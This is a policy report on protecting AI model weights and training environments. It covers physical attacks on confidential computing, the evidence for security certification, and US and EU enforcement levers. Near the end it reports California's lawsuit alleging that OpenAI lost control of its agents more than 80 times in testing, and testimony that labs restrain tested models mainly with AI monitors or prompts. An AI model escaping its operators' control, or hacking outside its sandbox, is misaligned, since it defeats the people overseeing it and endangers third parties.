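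Cost no longer seems a good reason to refuse the protection for a model that answers requests, although Wang and colleagues advise planning for 15–25% spare capacity. The cost for large training runs is harder to judge. At the $2 per accelerator-hour assumed earlier, a 30-day run on 50,000 accelerators costs $72 million, so a 10–13% penalty would add about $7–9 million. But Asad and Grunseid tested eight GPUs in one server and did not measure traffic between servers, which a run of that size needs constantly.

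### When the attacker can touch the machine

In 2025 several university teams defeated confidential computing products from Intel and AMD after gaining physical access to the servers. SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* describes an attack by researchers in Belgium and Britain. Another team recovered attestation keys and used them to undermine Nvidia's GPU protection, which depends on the processor's protection, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. That team's equipment cost under $1,000, which is within the budget of the weakest attacker RAND considers, so the main obstacle is getting physical access to the server.

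The makers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel (2025) took the same position but said that a setting on its newer processors gives extra protection against one kind of attack. Intel also advised anyone relying on a machine to understand how well its owner guards it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a general trend towards giving up resistance to physical attacks for speed.

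Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, thinks it is unrealistic as of 2026 to wait for robust hardware fixes, and proposes proving who manages the machine. Each processor has a unique number. A cloud company would sign a certificate for the number of every processor in its guarded buildings, and the customer's verifier would check that the number in the attestation report matches a certified one. A criminal who attacked a processor at home could then not pass it off as one in the cloud company's data centre. The check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. Intel offers a similar scheme for its processors, and AMD has one for cloud providers.

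This helps protect a hospital that rents from a well-run cloud company against outside attackers, but not against a technician inside the building, a case that Sakurai explicitly excludes. It also gives little assurance to a regulator checking a developer that owns its data centre, because the developer has the physical access that the attacks require and could, in principle, forge the reports meant to prove its compliance.

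A standard should therefore never accept attestation alone as proof that whoever controls the building has not tampered with the servers. An assessor would also have to visit, compare the processors' identifying numbers with the inventory, inspect the seals on the servers and review who has opened the racks. For the strongest attackers, Thiergart and colleagues require tamper protection in the accelerator itself, at a level that current products do not provide.

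### Do certified organisations suffer fewer breaches?

The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme offers two certificates, both covering firewalls, secure settings, user accounts, malware protection and software updates. The basic certificate rests on a self-assessment that a certification body reviews, and the Plus certificate adds independent technical tests. Both last a year.

The most striking evidence comes from insurance claims. Pye Tait Consulting, which evaluated the scheme for the government, quotes a finding based on 2022 data that certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2024) later put the figure at 92%. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech in October 2024, the cyber security minister said "we can now prove" that the scheme works, and cited the 92% figure.

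The figures do not prove that certification reduces claims, because careful firms may be more likely to seek a certificate. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 certified firms are all careful, and 1% of them make a claim each year, which gives 10 claims. Another 1,000 firms have no certificate. Of these, 200 are equally careful and make 2 claims, while 800 are careless and make 48, a rate of 6%. The certified group makes 80% fewer claims than the uncertified group, even though the certificate has had no effect.

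Real certificates probably have some effect, but there are signs of this bias. Certified organisations in Pye Tait Consulting's survey said they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway, and the evaluators suggest that these organisations may be "more predisposed" to security. Certified organisations were also more worried about a successful attack, scoring 5.8 on a ten-point scale compared with 3.7 for those that had never held a certificate. Take-up is low enough for such differences to matter. The Record reports that fewer than 1% of more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024.

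The evaluation cannot establish whether certification improves security. It compared survey answers from 606 current or former certificate holders with those from 516 organisations that had never been certified, and also drew on 33 interviews and three case studies. Most holders (82%) were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, but the evaluators did not count attacks. Certification bodies distributed much of the survey by forwarding it to their own customers, so satisfied customers may have been more likely to answer.

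Of 315 respondents asked whether requiring the certificate from suppliers had reduced incidents through those suppliers, 8% had noticed a reduction, 35% had not, and 57% were unsure or found it too difficult to say. This fits poorly with the minister's speech, which also said that organisations with this requirement have fewer such incidents.

There is better evidence for the controls than for the certificate. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues in which the five kinds of control mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined. But a firm can apply controls such as installing updates without paying for certification. The 80% figure also combines the basic certificate with Plus, so it cannot be used to judge whether outside testing adds anything to self-assessment.

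None of these results covers machine learning environments separately. Cyber Essentials is meant to stop common attacks from the internet, and Pye Tait Consulting states that the scheme does not address advanced, targeted attacks. Insurance claims would be a poor measure of theft of model weights, because a company that never notices that a checkpoint was copied will not file a claim.

A fairer test would follow the same organisations over time. Pye Tait Consulting considered surveying firms before certification and again at least a year later, but chose the quicker comparison. For machine learning, a government could offer free security assessments to 100 universities that train models on sensitive data, choosing 50 at random to go first. A year later, the same team of testers would try to steal a dummy checkpoint from all 100, without knowing which had been assessed. Random selection would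 spread the careful universities across both groups, and the attempted thefts would test security without relying on reported breaches.

### Who could do the checking?

Cyber Essentials has more than 340 certification bodies and 900 assessors, who issued about 41,000 certificates in the year to February 2024. That is around 46 per assessor, which is feasible because three-quarters of the certificates need no technical test. CMMC had 633 certified assessors before its suspension. Neither count shows how many assessors could inspect a training cluster.

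An assessor would have to know how to read an attestation report, find stray checkpoints and recognise when a fast network lets one customer see another's machines. SemiAnalysis found this network fault at one of the cloud companies it tested. Pairing a security assessor with a machine learning engineer would help, but many engineers with suitable experience probably work for the companies that need assessing. A scheme that hires them should not let them assess their recent employers.

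Another difficulty is that assessors have reasons to pass their clients. Cyber Essentials applicants pay for their own certification, and assessors are expected to advise the organisations they certify. Many clients value this advice. The security manager of Cafcass, a public body that advises family courts, called a close relationship with the assessor "key to being successful". But an assessor who has told a client how to fix its network has a reason to find that the fix worked, and one who fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient rival.

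The pressure would probably be stronger with the most capable AI developers, because there are so few that losing one as a client could cost an assessor much of its income. One remedy is for developers to pay the body that runs the scheme, which then chooses the assessor and sends a second team to recheck a sample of the results. Advice should come from a firm other than the assessor. The SL5 draft provides less independence, since it lets a company's own security chief approve its buildings.

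Developers have a fair reason to limit what assessors see. An assessor's notes on network layouts and unfixed weaknesses would be valuable to a thief, and an assessor with several clients would hold such notes on each of them. To limit this risk, the assessor can work on the developer's premises, leave the detailed notes there and take away only the findings that the customer or regulator needs.

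Attestation can reduce the exposure further. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* applies it to software that helps judge grant applications. Similarly, an assessor could read a developer's code once in a closed room and record its hash. An outsider could later confirm that the running system has the same hash without seeing the code or the weights.

This can confirm that an approved program is running, but it can't answer everything an assessor might ask about a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a judgement that detailed checks of what a customer is computing are "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", although confidential computing is getting closer to removing that need. For now, outside assessors have to see some of the developer's secrets, so the standard should set vetting and storage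 rules for them as strict as those for the developer's own staff.

### Is it only paperwork?

Many security specialists complain that organisations end up working to get the certificate rather than to improve security, and the British evidence gives them some support. An earlier evaluation of Cyber Essentials found that organisations mostly sought certification because a contract or customer demanded it, and some of those interviewed for the later evaluation called their certification body a "means to an end". Collecting screenshots for an assessor also takes up time that staff could spend removing old accounts.

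Defenders of certification can reply that without it, organisations often have no outside check on their security. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 53% of certificate holders appeared to have no other external assurance of their security, and 72% of those never certified followed no other security scheme, standard or set of principles. A specific requirement can also change what staff do. Cafcass, for example, says it now installs security updates within 14 days of release. Its security manager adds that the scheme saves him time he might have spent filling in questionnaires, which could take up to four hours.

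The reply is convincing for requirements that measure something close to the harm. An organisation can meet a requirement for a checkpoint policy by writing one, but a requirement that staff find a planted checkpoint within an hour is harder to meet with paperwork alone, and failing it shows the organisation what to fix. Even that test can tell the assessor little if the checkpoint is always planted in the same folder, so the scheme should vary the tests and keep the next one secret.

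## Who could enforce the standards?

Security tests change little unless someone can require organisations to take them or penalise those that fail. No authority in the United States or Europe has that power over every training environment. Government buyers, regulators, state attorneys general, export officials, insurers and judges each have a little of it.

### Government purchasing

A US agency that wants to put federal data in a commercial cloud normally has to pick a service with FedRAMP approval. An accredited outside assessor tests the service against a selection of SP 800-53 controls, and the provider has to keep supplying evidence afterwards. FedRAMP also specifies some details that NIST's controls leave open. For example, NIST lets an organisation choose who receives its assessment results, but FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* names FedRAMP and the agencies that use the service.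 A provider that doesn't meet the requirements can lose its approval and, with it, its federal customers.

The approval covers only the service the agency uses, so it can leave out the cluster where the developer trained the model. Agencies can close this gap with contract clauses. GSA buys for much of the US government, and its *Security and Privacy Requirements for IT Acquisition Efforts* (2025) includes requirements based on SP 800-171 for contractors' own systems. The Pentagon has CMMC for the same purpose but has suspended most of it.

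Such clauses get much of their force from the False Claims Act, a law against cheating the federal government. A supplier that knowingly misstates its security to get paid can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

In March 2025 the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million. It had told the Pentagon that it scored 104 for compliance with SP 800-171, on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. A consultant hired by the company later put the score at −142, and the company took almost a year to correct the score it had reported.

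That July, Illumina, which makes gene sequencers, agreed to pay $9.8 million over Justice Department allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with security weaknesses while claiming that their software met recognised standards. The department maintained that these claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. In September, Georgia Tech's research corporation agreed to pay $875,000 over allegations that a defence research laboratory had worked without antivirus software and that the university had submitted a security score for a campus-wide system that did not exist. No court ruled on the allegations in any of these cases.

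Insiders brought all three cases. This is an advantage over an audit, because an engineer may know about a checkpoint in a colleague's personal folder that an assessor's sample would miss. But the law punishes false statements, and a developer can have weak security without making one. It would be hard to prove that a developer lied when it promised "proportionate" protection for its weights, but much easier if it had certified that every checkpoint was encrypted. This is another reason to write requirements that an outsider can check.

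### Regulators of hospitals, banks and power companies

Hospitals, banks and utilities answer to a regulator whether or not they sell to the government. They prove compliance mostly with documents, such as a hospital's written risk analysis, a New York bank's signed yearly statement, or a utility's patch and configuration records.

In February 2025 HHS announced a $1.5 million HIPAA penalty against the eyewear company Warby Parker. Intruders had used passwords stolen from other websites to enter almost 200,000 customers' accounts. HHS found that the company had not analysed its risks properly or regularly reviewed its activity records.

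PayPal paid New York's financial regulator $2 million after staff without adequate training changed how the company delivered tax forms, which exposed customers' Social Security numbers. The regulator could apply the same reasoning to a bank that lets an untrained team alter a fraud model's data pipeline.

For the power grid, no comparable recent case is public. Regulators can impose more than $1 million per violation per day, but since 2020 they have kept their files on cyber security violations confidential. The largest known penalty before then was $10 million, imposed in 2019 for 127 violations by companies that the regulators did not name. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a description of an unfixed weakness would help an attacker. But the secrecy also means other utilities can't learn from the cases and outsiders can't tell how strict the regulators are.

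European bank supervisors have more leverage over technology suppliers. If a supplier on the DORA list refuses to hand over documents or admit inspectors, the lead overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover each day for up to six months. For a company with yearly turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million in total. Supervisors cannot fine a supplier that cooperates but ignores a recommendation to patch faster. They have to act through the banks, which they can ultimately order to stop using the service.

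The American cases all concern ordinary security failings, and none depended on a model's weights or training data. Sector regulators also have little authority over a developer that sells a general model to everyone. HHS, for instance, can take action against a company that handles a hospital's records, but it cannot regulate how that company protects a model trained on public text.

### Product law in the European Union

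The AI Act puts its security duties on whoever sells a high-risk system, so a hospital or employer does not have to negotiate for them. National market surveillance authorities will enforce Article 15, but if a bank uses the system, its financial supervisor will usually enforce it instead. These authorities can demand technical documentation and training data, and order a company to correct or withdraw a system. They can also fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. The Act's largest fines, €35 million or 7% of turnover, are reserved for prohibited uses.

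None of the Act's high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The delay gives CEN and CENELEC time to finish their cybersecurity standard. It also lets more systems reach the market before the duties apply, and those systems are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data counts as such a change.

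### Laws on the most capable models

The EU, California and New York have separate rules for developers of the most capable models. All three let each developer decide how strongly to protect its model weights.

In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with "systemic risk" and for the physical infrastructure that holds them. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses this risk. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. Under the voluntary code of practice, developers set their own security goals, so the AI Office will mostly check whether a goal is defensible and whether the developer met it. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model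 reaches the market, which leaves some doubt about how far the Office could inspect a cluster that holds an unreleased model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly addresses unreleased models. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

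A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak framework and following it. The law also counts the theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer whose best model was stolen by a foreign intelligence service might have no duty under the law to tell the state.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which also enforces Part 500 against banks. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

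The EU's 3% fine would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue, far more than a single California penalty. The attorney general's ability to hold a company to what it has published may matter more. Fortune reported in February 2026 that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which OpenAI disputes. Such disputes depend largely on how the company worded its framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the next version vague.

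### Conditions on chip exports

The most exact security terms for model weights in any US regulation came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office. Under its January 2025 "diffusion rule", a data centre operator could become a "validated end user" and import advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, BIS would have required the operator to:

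- meet the security requirements of FedRAMP High, the strictest FedRAMP level, plus nine further SP 800-53 controls
- rate advanced model weights, and secret training techniques, as high for confidentiality, integrity and availability
- have an accredited outside assessor attest to compliance every year
- keep the weights on devices that no other organisation uses
- monitor every connection through which someone could reach the weights, and cap its output at the rate its legitimate work needs
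- have no windows in the server rooms, and guards or alarms with a 15-minute response time
- vet everyone allowed into the data centre without an escort, and exclude people who had worked for certain governments, armed forces or intelligence services

If a connection was fast enough to transfer all the weights out within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, reviewed interface. For the example model with a trillion one-byte weights, that threshold is about 500 kilobits per second. Thiergart and colleagues later let each organisation set the equivalent figure. However, BIS allowed a high rate if the service was busy enough to justify it, so the cap alone would not have stopped a thief from hiding weights in ordinary answers.

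An operator that broke the terms could have lost its status and been refused further chips. An assessor could have checked almost all of the terms. But they would not have applied to operators that did not want the status, and BIS expressly exempted developers that published their weights.

No operator ever had to comply with the terms on weights. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gave companies a year, until January 2026, to meet the main security requirements. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule was to apply, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The official reasons, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, were that the rule would have stifled American innovation and undermined diplomatic relations. So there is no evidence on what the terms would have cost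 or how many operators would have met them.

The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury says companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance, and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the announcement counted as a rule. Only the Commerce Department could have enforced the terms, because it has exclusive responsibility for investigating breaches of export law, according to GAO. Companies could not always tell which older requirements still applied. In May 2026, BIS had to confirm that a 2023 licence requirement still covered foreign subsidiaries of companies from arms-embargoed countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

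The rules that followed focus less on how an operator guards a model. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of some chip sales to China from January. The buyer must describe its physical security and screen its remote users. An independent American laboratory tests a sample of the chips, but only to confirm that they are no more powerful than the exporter stated.

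On 19 November 2026 BIS formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. It also added a licence requirement, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing, with a threshold equal to roughly 760 Nvidia H200 chips, to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The requirement is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they can't import. A data centre with no such customers could comply while leaving its model weights badly protected.

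Export controls on chips may be the enforcement tool that a government could most easily use again for weight security. Developers can't train without accelerators, American companies design most of the best ones, and the security conditions are already written. But export controls don't apply to chips bought and used in the United States, where many of the most valuable weights are held.

### Insurers, customers and courts

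An insurer can set conditions without any new law. Applicants for cyber insurance usually have to describe their safeguards, and they can lose their cover if they answer falsely. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had claimed to use multi-factor login for its servers but used it only for its firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy.

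Insurers are less suited to enforcing standards for protecting model weights, because a copied checkpoint may never lead to a claim. They can also stop covering AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI in general liability policies. Customers can ask suppliers for audit rights, though small customers seldom get them.

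Courts can act even where no standard exists. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two broad laws, one against unfair or deceptive business practices and one against public nuisances, which are harms to rights a community shares. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

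The state wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation, as well as restitution and any profits from the alleged practices. The total penalty depends on what a judge counts as a violation. It would be $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, or $5 billion if each of a million misled customers did.

A court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices could matter more than any money the company has to pay. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta is seeking such an order. It would in effect be a binding security standard for one developer. The judge would have to decide what counts as adequate containment, and a published standard with tests for internet access and halting time would provide a firmer basis for that decision than competing expert testimony.

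OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards since July. The first point has some merit. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports testimony to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. If so, an order against OpenAI would not fix the same weakness at its competitors.

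Lawsuits are also slow, and they usually start after the harm. They can force a company to reveal more than it would choose, though California complains that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Other states are also pressing for answers, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15.

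### One overseer, many, or none?

The British government argued in a 2023 white paper that existing regulators should oversee AI in their own fields, without a new AI regulator. These regulators know how a hospital or a bank works and what a failure there would do. The approach works best for deployment environments. It is much weaker for training a general model, because the health, banking and power regulators would each have a reason to inspect the same cluster, and none would clearly have the authority to do so.

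Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want a single overseer for the most capable systems. Their 2025 bill, which has not become law, would require developers to submit these systems to the Department of Energy for testing, and would fine those who deployed them without doing so at least $1 million a day. IAPS also favours a common national standard, which NIST would develop. A single overseer could hire the few people who know how to inspect a training cluster and spare developers repeated audits, but it would also gather many companies' secrets in one place. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the same worry about the present voluntary scheme, that model details stored on federal systems could attract attackers.

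The Trump administration prefers voluntary cooperation. Its policy is in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026). Most of the order concerns the government's own defences. It gave agencies 30 days to prioritise the security of military and other national security systems, and told CISA to issue binding directives for civilian agencies. The Treasury also had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches.

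By 1 August, agencies also had to create a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber attacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry representatives had argued that a longer period would slow product releases.

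The order does not require developers to secure their own model weights. Its references to confidentiality and insider risk for these models concern how the government must protect what developers share. A related presidential memorandum tells defence, energy and intelligence officials to help companies improve data centre security by sharing intelligence, running joint tests or providing technical support.

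The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This stops agencies from using that section as authority for a licence, but Congress could still create one by law. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) reads the provision as a prohibition, which is broader than its wording supports.

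A voluntary scheme is quick to start, and companies may speak more openly to officials who can't fine them. The Congressional Research Service warns that such a scheme will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short. The government has also used compulsion. According to the same analysis, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. A developer might well prefer a published rule to such an order, which it can't plan for.

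State laws complicate all three positions. A December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. A few weeks earlier, 36 state attorneys general had urged Congress not to override those laws, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General, 2025). A single federal standard would spare companies from following several state laws at once. But if Congress overrode the state laws before it had a binding replacement, it would remove SB 53's duty to publish and follow a plan for protecting unreleased weights.

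### The levers side by side

| Lever | Whom it binds | Proof | Sanction | What it misses | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Cloud companies that serve US agencies | Outside assessment and continuing evidence | Loss of approval | Training clusters outside the approved service | In force |
| False Claims Act | Anyone who receives US government money | The company's own statements, often challenged by staff | Triple damages and penalties | Vague promises; firms without federal money | In force |
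| US sector regulators | Health, financial and power companies | Risk analyses, signed statements, logs | Fines | Most general-purpose developers | In force |
| DORA oversight | 19 designated suppliers | Documents and inspections | Daily fines for refusing to cooperate | Specialist AI companies, so far | In force |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that sell them in the EU | Technical documentation | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; withdrawal | Military uses; fraud detection | Duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
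| AI Act, systemic-risk models | Their developers, if they offer them in the EU | Security goals, documents, evaluations | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Perhaps unreleased models | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Published framework and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation | Weak frameworks; reports of thefts that injure nobody | In force |
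| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Published protocols and reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Smaller developers | Due to apply from January 2027 |
| 2025 diffusion rule | Operators that wanted easier access to chips | Yearly outside attestation | Loss of status and chips | Published weights; operators that did not apply | Never enforced; mostly repealed |
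| November 2026 chip rule | Exporters of advanced chips and large data centres with certain foreign customers | Licence application | Refusal of a licence; export penalties | How well operators guard weights | In force; open for comment |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies; developers only if they volunteer | Early access to models | None for developers | Developers that decline | In force |
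| Insurance | Policyholders | Answers on an application form | Loss of cover | Thefts that nobody notices | Voluntary |
| California's suit | OpenAI | Evidence in court | Court orders, penalties, loss of profits | Every other developer | Pending |
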